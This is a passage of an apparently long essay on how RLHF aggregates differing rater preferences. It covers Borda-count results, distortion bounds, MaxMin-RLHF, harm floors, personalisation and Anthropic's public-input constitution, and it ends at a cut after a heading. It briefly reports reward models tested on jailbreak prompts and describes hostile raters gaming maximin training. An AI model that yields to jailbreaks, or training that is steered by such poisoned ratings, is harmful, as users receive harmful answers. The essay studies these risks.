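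Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method using only such comparisons can always rank answers by their average benefit. But the fitted rewards do rank answers by average benefit if the disagreement behaves like random noise that affects every answer in the same way. The researchers also warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Their experiment with real ratings concerned conflicting instructions instead of conflicting groups. Raters had picked the more helpful answer in half of the dataset and the less harmful one in the other half. The researchers tested reward models on "jailbreaks", prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained on the harmlessness half preferred the harmful answer 4% of the time, one trained on the helpfulness half 52%, and one trained on both 25%. The researchers then had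 a model estimate a range of scores for each answer and used the low end of the range to judge it. This reduced the rate from 25% to 13%, with a small loss of accuracy on ordinary questions. Using the low end resembles maximin, and it doesn't require a record of which instruction each rater followed.

### Unanimous preferences that the reward reverses

The Borda result assumes that any answer can receive any reward. In practice, a reward model computes the reward from features of the text, which restricts the rankings it can produce. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied the case in which the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. They checked it against two standards from social choice theory:

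- Pareto optimality: if every rater prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer gets the higher reward.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if the majority's verdicts on all pairs form a single ranking that the model can express, the rewards follow that ranking.

Fitting a weighted sum with the Bradley-Terry formula can violate both requirements. The three-answer example shows how the second can fail, since the majority's verdicts form the ranking a, b, c while the Borda count puts b first. It is more surprising that the first can fail, because the Borda count itself never reverses a unanimous preference.

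A simplified version of the proof uses two features, detail and warmth. Suppose the majority likes both but cares mostly about warmth, while the minority dislikes detail and is indifferent to warmth. Two answers are nearly identical, but the second is slightly less detailed and slightly warmer. Everyone prefers the second, the majority because it is warmer and the minority because it is less detailed. But the scoring model is also fitted to all the other comparisons, where the two groups disagree about detail. It can reward detail too much and warmth too little, and therefore score the second answer lower than the first.

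Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical. They constructed cases in which the method fails but did not measure how often it fails in practice. Large reward models can also learn new features during training, so they are less restricted than a weighted sum of fixed features.

They also designed a rule that meets both standards. It ranks answers by how many others each one beats by majority, as far as the model can express that ranking, and never reverses a unanimous preference. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) proposes another way to meet such standards, using linear programming. But a rule of this kind would choose answer a in the 60–40 example, because a majority ranks it first. The minority would lose its accidental protection under the Borda count and gain only a guarantee that applies when everyone agrees. Someone worried about persistent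 minorities therefore has little reason to prefer the rule, except that it is less sensitive to which answers the developer includes.

### How much average benefit the ratings can hide

A developer might accept that some people lose out if the chatbot does as much good as possible overall. Gölz and colleagues asked whether RLHF produces such a chatbot. In their model, each person's benefit from an answer is a number between 0 and 1. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability that a rater picks one answer over another, based on the rater's own benefits multiplied by β. The higher β is, the more reliably raters pick the answer that benefits them more. At β = 5, a rater who gains 1 from answer A and nothing from answer B picks A 99% of the time, while a rater who gains only 0.1 more from A than from B picks A 62% of the time.

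A method's distortion is the best achievable average benefit divided by the average benefit the method delivers, in the worst case. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and 2 means that users could have been twice as well off on average. If each rater makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below:

(β ÷ 2) × (1 + e^−β) ÷ (1 − e^−β)

At β = 5, this is about 2.5. The proof relies on a minority with a lot at stake. Suppose about 20 people in 100 gain 1 from a special answer and nothing from any ordinary answer, while the other 80 gain nothing from the special answer and 0.1 from each ordinary one. When raters compare the special answer with an ordinary one, the minority picks the special answer 99% of the time and the majority picks it 38% of the time, for an average of 50%. Raters are also evenly divided between any two ordinary answers. Every comparison therefore looks like a tie,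 although the special answer brings about 2.5 times as much average benefit as any other.

The information disappears because picks understate strong preferences. The minority in this example has ten times as much at stake as the majority, but its picks are only about four times as far from an even split as the majority's. A larger sample of raters would only confirm the ties.

RLHF can do worse than this minimum. With no penalty for moving away from the starting model, its distortion is at most the square of the formula above, or about 6.4 at β = 5. When the chatbot must stay close to the starting model, Gölz and colleagues found that distortion can grow exponentially with β, and that it has no upper limit for some ways of choosing which pairs to compare.

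RLHF favours a tiny minority in the exponential case. Suppose 3% of people gain 1 from answer b and nothing from a or c. The other 97% gain 0.2 from a, nothing from b, and 1 from c. If raters see a and b almost exclusively against c, then at β = 5, b wins 3.6% of its comparisons and a wins 3.2%. The reward model therefore scores b above a, although a would beat b by 71% to 29% if raters compared them directly. If the starting model almost never produces c, and the penalty keeps c rare, training pushes the chatbot towards b. The average benefit is then 0.03, compared with 0.19 from a. High distortion means people are worse off on average, and either a majority or a minority can bear the loss.

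Oko, Ulichney and colleagues are more favourable to RLHF in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*. They analyse a version that limits extreme rewards, and in their subtitle they call RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner". A summary of the paper focuses on the mismatch between the answers that raters compare and those the starting model tends to give, which produces the result in the example with the 3% minority.

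An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee. It uses no rewards and looks for a mixture of answers that no other permitted mixture would beat in pairwise comparisons. But Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) point out in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* that this guarantee applies to the average over all users and not to subgroups. A method with low distortion can therefore still serve a small group badly.

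### Matching the ratings and maximising the reward

Wojtowicz and colleagues reached a conclusion that sounds much more favourable to minorities. They assumed that each person's benefit is a weighted sum of an answer's features and that the chatbot faces the same mix of choices in use as in training. Under these assumptions, a model fitted to pooled ratings has the same expected effect on each person's welfare as drawing a rater at random for every question and following that rater's choice. If each rater always makes the same choice between the same answers, and all raters are equally likely to label any question, this is a random dictatorship, in which a group that supplies 20% of the ratings has 20% of the influence.

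Other researchers have found that RLHF nearly eliminates minority views. Both conclusions can be true because they describe different stages of training. The fitted model in the proof chooses between two answers using Bradley-Terry probabilities, so it chooses an answer that 20% of raters prefer about 20% of the time. Reinforcement learning then trains the chatbot to maximize reward, which makes an answer with a lower reward rare even if many people prefer it.

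Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, calculated how rare. Let λ be the weight of the penalty for leaving the starting model, and let p be the share of raters who prefer an answer to its only rival. At the end of ideal training, the chatbot gives the answer with a probability proportional to:

(its probability in the starting model) × p^(1/λ)

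The table assumes that the starting model gives both answers equally often.

| Raters who prefer the first answer | Chatbot gives it when λ = 1 | Chatbot gives it when λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% |

The chatbot reproduces the raters' shares when λ = 1. At λ = 0.1, the formula raises each share to the tenth power, so a lead of 80 to 20 becomes about a million to one. Slocum and colleagues report that developers typically choose values between 0.01 and 0.1, citing work published from 2022 to 2024. These results are predicted from the formula, not measured in chatbots, and real training may stop short of them.

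Hard optimisation favours the answer with the highest reward, which may not be the majority's favourite when there are three answers. In the 60–40 example, a chatbot that starts with equal probabilities for the three answers and is trained with λ = 0.1 would give b, the minority's first choice, about 95% of the time.

The starting model can also override the ratings. If it already gives the majority's answer 99% of the time, an 80–20 split among raters becomes a 99.7–0.3 split in the trained model's answers, even with λ = 1. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the extreme form of this "preference collapse". The trained model therefore reflects the raters' split only if the starting model was balanced and the optimisation was gentle.

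Some amplification is useful. In one widely used dataset, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and Slocum and colleagues note that much of this is thought to be random error. When disagreement is random error, amplifying the more common pick corrects mistakes, as a majority label does. Slocum and colleagues propose a training method with separate controls for the variety of answers and for closeness to the starting model. In theory, one setting restores proportional shares if the starting model is balanced. They found that a setting between this one and standard training worked best, because answer quality fell when variety was too high.

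Proportional shares are also less attractive in a chatbot than in a parliament. A user in the 20% would get their preferred answer one time in five, and users who did not want that answer would get it just as often. On factual questions, the chatbot would repeat a popular mistake as often as people make it, which would benefit nobody.

Random dictatorship, which follows one randomly chosen rater, does not prevent serious losses either. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this on Community Alignment, a 2025 dataset of people's preferences among language-model answers, using preference vectors for 2,387 annotators. They compared pooled RLHF with random dictatorship and with the model that gave the highest total welfare. Under all three, some annotators did worse than if the chatbot had chosen between two answers at random. The researchers could prevent this by setting a minimum for each person's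 welfare, but this lowered the average.

### Where the 99% figure comes from

People who claim that RLHF erases minorities often say that models trained this way assign more than 99% probability to majority opinions. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025) give this figure in *Position* and attribute it to a recent study, which they don't cite. It probably comes from *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), which put questions from American opinion surveys to nine language models and recorded the probability each model gave to each possible answer.

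One of the nine, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, typically gave over 99% probability to a single reply. People's opinions varied much more, even within one political party. The reply it favoured was not necessarily the majority's. On contentious topics, its replies came closest to the most common views among liberals and moderates, and it expressed 99% approval of Joe Biden. The most common view among liberals may be a minority view in the country as a whole. On a question with four or five possible replies, even the most common one may have the support of less than half the public.

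The finding therefore supports only the narrower claim that one early model, trained with human feedback, reduced a range of opinions to a single one on most questions. Slocum and colleagues' formula predicts this result under hard optimisation, but the survey results cannot show that hard optimisation caused it. A conservative whose views the model never expressed on a question had reason to complain, whether or not conservatives were the minority on it.

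### A test with simulated raters

Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) argue in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* that pooling ratings is unfair in itself, because a group's influence on the reward model depends on how many comparisons it contributes. They tested this on 971 comparisons from 60 simulated raters, who judged answers to 20 prompts. The raters were in three groups of 20. One group preferred concise answers of 20 to 35 words, another preferred detailed answers of 60 to 90 words, and the third preferred technical answers of 40 to 60 words. Raters followed their group's preference 80% to 85% of the time.

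The researchers trained one reward model on everyone's comparisons. They then sorted the raters into three clusters by the answers they preferred and trained a separate reward model for each cluster. The table shows how often the models predicted the picks of raters who were not in the training data.

| Group | One pooled reward model | Separate reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Group called the "majority" | 56.2% | 63.5% |
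| First group called a "minority" | 41.2% | 68.8% |
| Second group called a "minority" | 40.3% | 73.1% |
| All raters | 46.9% | 67.9% |
| Gap between best and worst group | 15.9 points | 9.6 points |

Separate models helped all three groups, and the two that had done worst gained most. This is good evidence that one reward model cannot serve people who want opposite things. It is much weaker evidence about minorities, because the three groups were the same size and the "majority" was the group that the pooled model predicted best. The pooled model was also right less than half the time overall, so guessing would have done slightly better. The reward model was very simple, which may explain part of that result.

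The test set was also small. It contained roughly 240 comparisons made by a quarter of the raters, or about 80 per group, so each group's figure could easily be off by several points. Gopinadh and colleagues did not train a chatbot, and they describe the study as a diagnosis in a controlled setting. Its numbers are weak evidence of how large the gap would be among real users.

### Who the raters are

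In all of these results, a group's influence comes from its share of the ratings, which may differ greatly from its share of the chatbot's users.

The best-documented raters are the crowdworkers for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, citing OpenAI's own account, describes them as mostly young, Southeast Asian or white, and college-educated. Almost none were 65 or older. The paper's survey comparison found that the opinions of OpenAI's feedback-trained models were closest to those of liberal, well-educated and high-income Americans. The opinions of models without such training were closer to those of people with moderate views and lower incomes.

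This change suggests that human feedback moved the models towards people like the raters, but the study could not confirm this because OpenAI had not published who rated answers for its commercial systems. Raters are also not the whole explanation, since all nine models, including those never trained on ratings, poorly matched the opinions of people over 65, widowed people and frequent churchgoers. Telling a model to answer as a member of a group usually brought its answers somewhat closer to that group's opinions, but the gaps between groups remained.

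Community Alignment is much better for studying disagreement because it links comparisons to the people who made them. This let Wojtowicz and colleagues fit a separate preference vector for each annotator. They found that annotators often wanted opposite things, whereas people in their data on kidney allocation differed mainly in how strongly they felt. Knowing who made each comparison removes one kind of hidden context, but a pool of more than two thousand people can still leave out the same groups as a smaller one, depending on how its organisers recruit.

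There is little evidence about the raters behind today's commercial chatbots. Sahoo and colleagues assert that developers collect only 1,000 to 10,000 comparisons, often from contractors in one region, chosen partly because they agree with each other. They offer little support for this and give similar figures for the number of raters and the number of comparisons, which are very different quantities. Their description may fit some projects, but it is a poor basis for estimating how far any current chatbot neglects a minority. To make that estimate, outsiders would need to know who the raters were, which answers they compared, and how hard the developer optimised against the reward.

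The right pool of raters also depends on what the ratings are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes between raters who extend the designers' own judgment, raters who provide evidence about what is true or what people think, and raters who act as an authority on behalf of the public. A company that wants its style guide applied consistently can reasonably hire people who agree with it. One that wants to know whether medical answers are correct needs doctors more than a cross-section of society. But if a company says its chatbot reflects the public's values, it is treating raters as representatives, and people whose views are missing from the pool can fairly ask who chose the raters. Even then, the raters have little say, since they cannot object to how the developer combines their ratings.

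## Training a chatbot for its least satisfied group

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that developers treat raters as interchangeable when they pool ratings. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) proposed learning a separate reward model for each group of raters. Their method then applies maximin to the groups by training one chatbot to raise whichever group's score is currently lowest.

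### Why pooled ratings fit a small group badly

Suppose 20% of raters pick answer A over answer B 90% of the time, and the other 80% pick A only 20% of the time. In the pooled data, A wins 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 34% of comparisons. A reward model fitted to this data predicts 34% for every rater, which is wrong by 56 percentage points for the minority and by 14 for the majority.

Chakraborty and colleagues prove that a mismatch of this kind carries over to the finished chatbot. They define a group's alignment gap as the reward it loses, by its own standards, because it gets the shared chatbot instead of one trained for that group alone. The gap is at least:

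constant × ε × (1 − η)

Here η is the group's share of the raters, and ε measures how much its choices differ from those of the other groups. The guaranteed gap is therefore largest for small groups with unusual choices. The proof assumes unlimited data and rewards that are weighted sums of features.

The researchers call their theorem an impossibility result, but it doesn't favour maximin over other rules. If two groups want different things, no shared chatbot can serve both as well as a custom-built one for each, however developers train it. This limit also applies to MaxMin-RLHF, which produces a shared chatbot. The theorem shows that when groups disagree, a shared chatbot serves some people less well, and that pooling preferences can make small groups bear much of that loss. The researchers base their case for maximin instead on an egalitarian principle from social choice theory.

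### Finding the groups and helping the lowest

The method has two stages. The first four steps find the groups, and the last two train the chatbot.

1. Choose how many groups to look for, and start with a reward model for each.
2. Assign every rater to the group whose reward model best predicts that rater's choices.
3. Refit each reward model to the comparisons made by the raters now assigned to it.
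4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the assignments settle.
5. Calculate the average reward that each group's model gives to the chatbot's current answers, and find the lowest.
6. Adjust the chatbot to raise that group's reward, with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, and return to step 5.

The least satisfied group can change from one round to the next, so training may alternate between groups. Raters don't have to state their age or politics, because their choices determine their group. But the developer must know which comparisons came from the same person. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) lists this need for rater identities among the limitations of some earlier methods, and proposes using anonymous feedback instead to learn the main directions in which people differ.

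### What the experiments found

The first test used GPT-2, a small, old language model, to complete film reviews. In the training data, 80% of the preferences favoured positive reviews and 20% favoured short ones. Training on the pooled data made the reviews positive but long, while MaxMin-RLHF made them positive and short. This was an easy case, because a short, positive review satisfies both groups.

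A larger test used Tulu2-7B, an open model from 2023, and had GPT-4 simulate raters from three pairs of groups with contrasting preferences. For one pair, the researchers varied the groups' relative sizes and trained a single reward model on the pooled comparisons. Its accuracy for the smaller group fell from 70% when the groups were equal to 49% at two to one and 42% at ten to one. For the larger group, it rose from 67% to 72%.

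The researchers then had GPT-4 judge whether each trained chatbot or the original Tulu2-7B gave the better answer to each of 50 questions. The table shows the trained chatbots' win rates for the second group in each pair, which was the minority whenever the group sizes were unequal.

| Training | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 60.0% | 56.0% | 55.6% |
| Pooled ratings, equal groups | 52.0% | 54.0% | 52.6% |
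| Pooled ratings, ten to one | 45.1% | 46.0% | 45.0% |

The first group's win rate stayed between 53% and 58% in all nine cases, so it lost very little when the second group was helped. The second group gained 10 to 15 points compared with pooled training at a ten-to-one ratio. But Chakraborty and colleagues describe the groups as evenly split when they inferred them, and give one MaxMin-RLHF result per pair, so it is fairer to compare that result with pooled training on equal groups, where the gain was only 2 to 8 points. With 50 questions, luck alone could easily move a win rate by seven points. The method also sorted every simulated user into the right group after four rounds, which would probably be harder with real people, whose tastes are less uniform.

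*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated the film-review test with minorities of different sizes. The minority had to supply about 20% of the data before MaxMin-RLHF brought it close to parity with the majority. Each group's reward model learns only from that group's comparisons, so a small group's model is inaccurate. When MaxMin-RLHF prioritizes that group, it trains the chatbot on a wrong estimate of what the group wants.

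Their alternative has one component that learns from everyone's comparisons and another that learns how each group differs. They compared the two methods on film reviews and school mathematics problems. For the reviews, both simulated groups liked short ones, but the minority cared more about positive ones. For the mathematics problems, both groups wanted correct answers, but the majority wanted them brief and the minority wanted detailed, step-by-step explanations. The table shows the minority's average satisfaction.

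| Minority's share | Reviews, MaxMin-RLHF | Reviews, SharedRep-RLHF | Maths, MaxMin-RLHF | Maths, SharedRep-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Sharing data helped the smallest minorities in both tasks. In mathematics, however, MaxMin-RLHF did better once the minority reached 15%, possibly because a group with enough data of its own gains little from the majority's data, which may even make its reward model less accurate. Neither method came close to the scores maximin achieved when given the groups' true preferences (0.808 for reviews and 0.415 for mathematics).

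Later work still considers the lowest-scoring group, but doesn't always rely on that group's score alone. *APPA* (2026), a method for training on data that stays with separate groups, reports both the average score across groups and the lowest group's score, so readers can see whether an improvement for the lowest group came at the others' expense.

### The data do not show who is worst off

Maximin requires comparing how well off different groups are, which can't be inferred from comparisons between answers. Bradley-Terry predictions depend only on differences between rewards, so adding the same constant to every reward leaves the predictions unchanged, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. Suppose two groups' reward models score two answers as follows.

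| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Group 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Group 2 after adding 3 | 4 | 6 |

With the original scores, the lower score is 1 for A and 2 for B, so maximin picks B. After the addition, the lower score is 4 for A and 2 for B, so maximin picks A. Both versions predict that members of group 2 will choose B over A 88% of the time, so collecting more comparisons would never show which version was right.

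Letting the chatbot vary its answers doesn't help. Under maximin, it would then give A 20% of the time with the original scores and 80% after the addition.

Ordinary RLHF avoids this problem because it has only one reward model, and adding 3 to every answer's reward doesn't change which answer scores highest. Adding up the two groups' scores avoids it too, since A wins by 6 to 5 before the change and by 9 to 8 after it. Maximin is vulnerable because it compares one group's level with another's. The MaxMin-RLHF algorithm has no step that sets the constants, so which group gets help could depend on accidents such as the starting values of its reward model.

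Mukherjee and colleagues argue that the worst-off group is the one whose ideal chatbot would vary its answers the most, which would let developers identify that group from its preferences alone. But adding a large enough constant to one group's scores changes which group scores lowest without changing either group's ideal chatbot. Their claim can therefore hold only if something else has already fixed the constants.

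One way to fix them is to measure each answer against a baseline, such as an answer drawn at random. Group 1's average score for A and B is 3.5, so A becomes +1.5 and B becomes −1.5. Group 2's average is 2, so A becomes −1 and B becomes +1. Maximin now picks A, because its lower score is −1 and B's is −1.5. Adding 3 to group 2's scores also adds 3 to its average, so the result stays the same. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes similar corrections that subtract an average or measure everything from a reference answer, but within a single reward model.

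This repair assumes that a random answer leaves both groups equally well off. If all the available answers are in a language that group 2 reads poorly, the baseline still sets both groups to zero, which hides the disadvantage that maximin is supposed to address.

The baseline also depends on which answers are in the draw. Suppose the developer adds answer C, which scores −7 for group 1 and 2 for group 2. Group 1's average falls to 0 and group 2's stays at 2. Relative to the new baseline, A scores +5 for group 1 and −1 for group 2, while B scores +2 and +1, so maximin switches to B. Both groups prefer B to C, but adding C changes the winner because it makes group 1 look better off.

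Even with a sound baseline, one point of reward may not mean the same thing to each group. As with the Moral Machine's preference vectors, consistent choices produce large numbers whether people care a great deal or are just paying attention. Rawls compared primary goods such as income, which an outsider can observe. A developer who wants to know which users a chatbot serves worst would also need observable evidence, such as whether people in each group accomplished what they were using it for.

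### Hidden minorities and extreme ones

The Tulu2-7B test had two groups of raters, and the researchers looked for two. If there had been three, the raters in the smallest would have ended up in whichever larger group they most resembled. That group's average could then hide their low scores. Suppose 95 members of a group score the chatbot at 4 and the other five score it at −6, for an average of 3.5. If everyone in a second group scores it at 3, training will help the second group, although the five people in the first are much worse off.

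Rigobon (2023), in *From Utilitarian to Rawlsian Designs for Algorithmic Fairness*, describes this approach as Rawlsian between groups and utilitarian within them. He argues that applying maximin to individuals is closer to Rawls's original position, and it removes the need to define groups. But a single rater provides too few comparisons to train an accurate reward model. Looking for more groups causes a similar problem because each group then has less data.

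Applying maximin to individuals also gives great power to outliers. Data scientists often discard unusual cases as noise, but as Rigobon notes, under maximin these cases determine how good the outcome is. A small, extreme group can have the same effect. If 1% of raters would be satisfied only by a chatbot that refused to discuss contraception with anyone, they might remain the lowest-scoring group throughout training. Each small step towards their ideal would then count as an improvement, however much the other 99% lost, as long as nobody else fell below them. Harsanyi criticised maximin for allowing this kind of trade-off in other settings.

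Hostile raters could exploit the maximin rule by consistently choosing whatever the chatbot is least likely to say. Its usual answers would then score very low with them, and they would appear to be the worst-off group. Under pooled training, their influence would depend on how many comparisons they supplied, but under maximin even a tiny group can direct the training if the method identifies it as separate. Maximin can't distinguish a neglected need from an unreasonable demand, so designers would have to decide beforehand which demands count.

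Rigobon proposes a compromise between maximin and maximising the total. It measures how badly a model serves each person as a loss, and picks the model with the lowest value of:

(1 ÷ λ) × log(average of e^(λ × loss))

When λ is close to zero, this is nearly the average loss, and when λ is very large, it is nearly the worst person's loss. Suppose model X gives nine people a loss of 1 and one person a loss of 4, while model Y gives all ten a loss of 2. Lower scores are better, and Y scores 2 whatever λ is. X scores about 1.6 at λ = 0.5, so X is better there, but it scores about 2.9 at λ = 2, so Y is better. Someone has to choose λ, but the choice is explicit, and an outlier who would gain almost nothing no longer automatically overrides everyone else.

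None of these adjustments gives the groups a say in how the chatbot is trained. In MaxMin-RLHF, an algorithm assigns raters to groups that they may not recognise, and they have no way to dispute the assignment. A group's score may rise without anyone in it having agreed to the change.

### A minimum for each person

Wojtowicz and colleagues, who showed that a reward model fitted to pooled ratings can act like a randomly chosen rater, also studied a less demanding protection than maximin, called a harm floor. The designer sets a minimum level of welfare for each person, then chooses the model with the highest total welfare among those that keep everyone at or above it. Welfare is measured relative to choosing between two answers at random, so a floor of zero means that nobody does worse than with random choice. Designers can always meet a floor of zero because random choice itself meets it.

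Suppose a chatbot can answer in style X, which gives 90 people a gain of 1 each and 10 people a loss of 1 each, or in style Y, which gives all 100 people a gain of 0.25 each. It can also mix the two styles.

| Rule | How often it uses X | Each of the 90 | Each of the ten | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 100% | +1 | −1 | 80 |
| Floor of −0.5 | 60% | +0.7 | −0.5 | 58 |
| Floor of zero | 20% | +0.4 | 0 | 36 |
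| Maximin | 0% | +0.25 | +0.25 | 25 |

The floor has the same effect as giving extra weight to the people it protects. If each of the ten counted as 5.4 people, the two styles would have equal weighted totals, and a planner would be willing to mix them. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this equivalence holds generally. The extra weight goes only to people who would otherwise fall below the floor.

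Raising everyone's minimum threshold as far as possible produces maximin. *Projection Optimization* (2025) similarly shows that, for MaxMin-RLHF, a suitable minimum threshold comes close to the maximin result. *MPO* (2025) describes maximin as maximising a weighted sum of the groups' rewards, with the weights always chosen to make that sum as low as possible.

A floor of zero also avoids part of the problem of comparing different people's scores. Multiplying all of one person's scores by ten never turns a gain into a loss, so it doesn't affect whether that person is above the floor, although it does affect the total that the designer maximises. As with any rule that has this baseline, using this floor means treating random choice as an acceptable minimum, which it may not be for someone whom both answers would harm.

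The researchers used the fitted preferences of the 2,387 Community Alignment annotators to calculate, without training a chatbot, how harm floors would affect each annotator. The floors protected the annotators whom the other rules had left worse off than random choice would have, but average welfare fell as the floor rose towards zero.

Most of that loss came from protecting a few people. When the researchers removed one of them from the calculation, everyone else did better, because the model could move back towards the highest total. The pattern was similar when they let each person lose up to 5% of their largest possible gain.

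The floor reduces the benefit to the rest, which could be described as a burden these few people impose. It could just as well be described as what is required to avoid harming them, because without the floor, the others would get part of their benefit from a model that leaves these people worse off than chance. Wojtowicz and colleagues also describe the opposite constraint, which limits how much accommodating one person may reduce the welfare of the rest. It would guard against extreme preferences, but it could also weaken the protection of someone with an unusual and legitimate need.

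The test is weaker evidence about which people are hard to protect without making others less satisfied. The annotators made 57 comparisons each on average, and their fitted preferences correctly predicted 74.5% of the choices that the researchers held back for testing. Estimates of how annotators affected one another, made from two random halves of the data, correlated at only 0.39. Some people may therefore be at the lowest satisfaction level because the model estimated their preferences wrongly.

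### A different chatbot for each user

Maximin and harm floors both assume that everyone gets the same chatbot. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that even methods designed for diverse preferences can reduce several acceptable answers to one target. If one user wants a short answer and another a long one, the obvious solution is to give each what they want.

Gârbacea argues for personalised models on these grounds. A developer can store a compact description of each user's preferences, train a small add-on for each user, or include the user's past conversations in the model's input. She cites improvements of 15–30% over unpersonalised models on the LaMP benchmark, and argues that personalisation can serve users with minority preferences much better without making the service worse for anyone else. She acknowledges risks, including manipulation and filter bubbles, in which people see only what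 fits their existing views.

Brodkey and colleagues developed a compromise between one shared model and a separate model for each person. It gives different groups different mixtures of answers, and one user can belong to several groups. The method is designed to serve each group nearly as well as the best single mixture for that group would, so the developer never has to decide which group is worst off.

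A test of the method used people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person for training. The group that the method served worst would have been 8% more satisfied on average with the best single mixture. For Nash learning, which gives everyone the same mixture, the figure was 28%. But the developer must name the groups in advance, and the method needs more data when the smallest group is smaller. If that group makes up 1% of users, the overall sample must be about ten times as large as if it made up 10%. The welfare guarantee also assumes that everyone's satisfaction lies on the same scale from 0 to 1.

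Personalisation works best when an answer affects only the person who reads it. If a manager uses a chatbot to rank job applicants, a model that fits the manager's preferences perfectly may still treat the applicants unfairly. The applicants can't protect themselves by personalising their own chatbots, because the manager's chatbot produces the ranking. Gârbacea's proposal deals with some of these cases through universal safety limits that no user can change, but someone still has to set those limits, and people disagree about what they should be.

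## Asking the public to write a chatbot's rules

Even a chatbot that adapts to each user needs some rules that apply to everyone, and the company that makes it usually writes them. In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public input into AI, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on them. Anthropic then trained a model on the result. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues say they believe it was the first language model fine-tuned on principles collected from the public.

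The experiment used a training method called Constitutional AI. The developer supplies a list of principles, the "constitution", with entries such as "Choose the response that is least threatening or aggressive." A model compares two possible answers to a prompt and picks the one that fits a principle better, and these picks train the chatbot. Anyone can read a constitution and object to a line in it, whereas in RLHF the values are implicit in thousands of raters' choices.

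### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

The survey company PureSpectrum recruited 1,002 adults to match the American population by age, gender, income and geography. They took part through Polis, open-source software that governments in Taiwan, Finland and elsewhere have used for public consultations. Participants see one short statement at a time and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass". They can also write statements for others to vote on, but they don't reply to one another.

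The organisers supplied 21 initial statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's constitution. Participants then contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each. (The organisers give the average as 34, which does not fit their totals.) The Collective Intelligence Project moderated the statements alone, using criteria it had agreed with Anthropic, and 275 remained. It removed duplicates, nonsense and hateful remarks, but also statements it considered irrelevant or technically infeasible. One removed statement would have restricted AI use by people with a criminal record. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023) gives this removal as an example of a subjective call, so the moderators' judgement, rather than the vote, protected that minority.

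The organisers ranked the 275 statements by group-aware consensus, a score that is high only if every opinion group tends to agree. They took statements from the top of the ranking until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution, because they did not want to risk a training failure. They then merged overlapping statements and reworded them as instructions, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." The finished constitution had 75 principles.

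Merging duplicate statements reduced the weight of popular ideas, since a rule that many people had proposed then appeared only once. Anthropic concedes that keeping the duplicates would in some sense have preserved majority opinion better, and is not sure it made the right choice. The public also had no say in the length of its constitution. The cut-off was a score of 0.723, slightly above the median of 0.70, so more than half of the 275 statements fell below it.

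### Multiplying the groups' support

Polis finds opinion groups from the votes alone. It places participants on a two-dimensional map, where people who voted alike are close together, and a clustering algorithm divides the map into groups. Here it found two groups, with 708 and 386 members before the organisers removed invalid participants.

A statement's score is the product of the shares of people in each group who agree with it. Suppose there are two groups, one with 900 members and the other with 100.

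| Statement | Agree in the group of 900 | Agree in the group of 100 | Agree overall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 20% | 87.5% | 0.19 |
| B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.49 |
| C | 20% | 95% | 27.5% | 0.19 |
| D | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 |

A ranks first by total support but ties for last with C by group-aware consensus, although more than three times as many people support A as support C. Group-aware consensus counts the groups equally whatever their size, so a member of the small group has far more influence than a member of the large one. Only D would have met Anthropic's cut-off.

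*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process involves "a kind of rule by the majority", in which principles that most participants chose would govern everyone. This is true for people outvoted within their own group, but the process requires much broader agreement than a majority vote does. A statement could reach 0.723 only if at least 72.3% of each group agreed. In the example, 28 members of the small group could block a rule that the other 972 people all supported.

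Multiplication is one way to reward agreement across groups, and *Community by Design* (2025) calls the score "largely ad hoc". Maximin would instead rank each statement by its support in the group that supports it least. The two methods often agree, but a statement with 100% support in the large group and 50% in the small one scores 0.50 under multiplication, ahead of B. Maximin would put B first, because B's lowest support in either group is 70%.

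The measured shares are also imprecise. If all the votes had gone to the 275 remaining statements, each would have received about 139 on average, including about 49 from the smaller group. With 49 votes, measured support for a statement that 80% of that group favors could easily fall anywhere from 69% to 91%. Most of the uncertainty comes from this smaller group, and chance may have determined which side of the cut-off many nearby statements fell on.

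### Blocking a rule and enacting one

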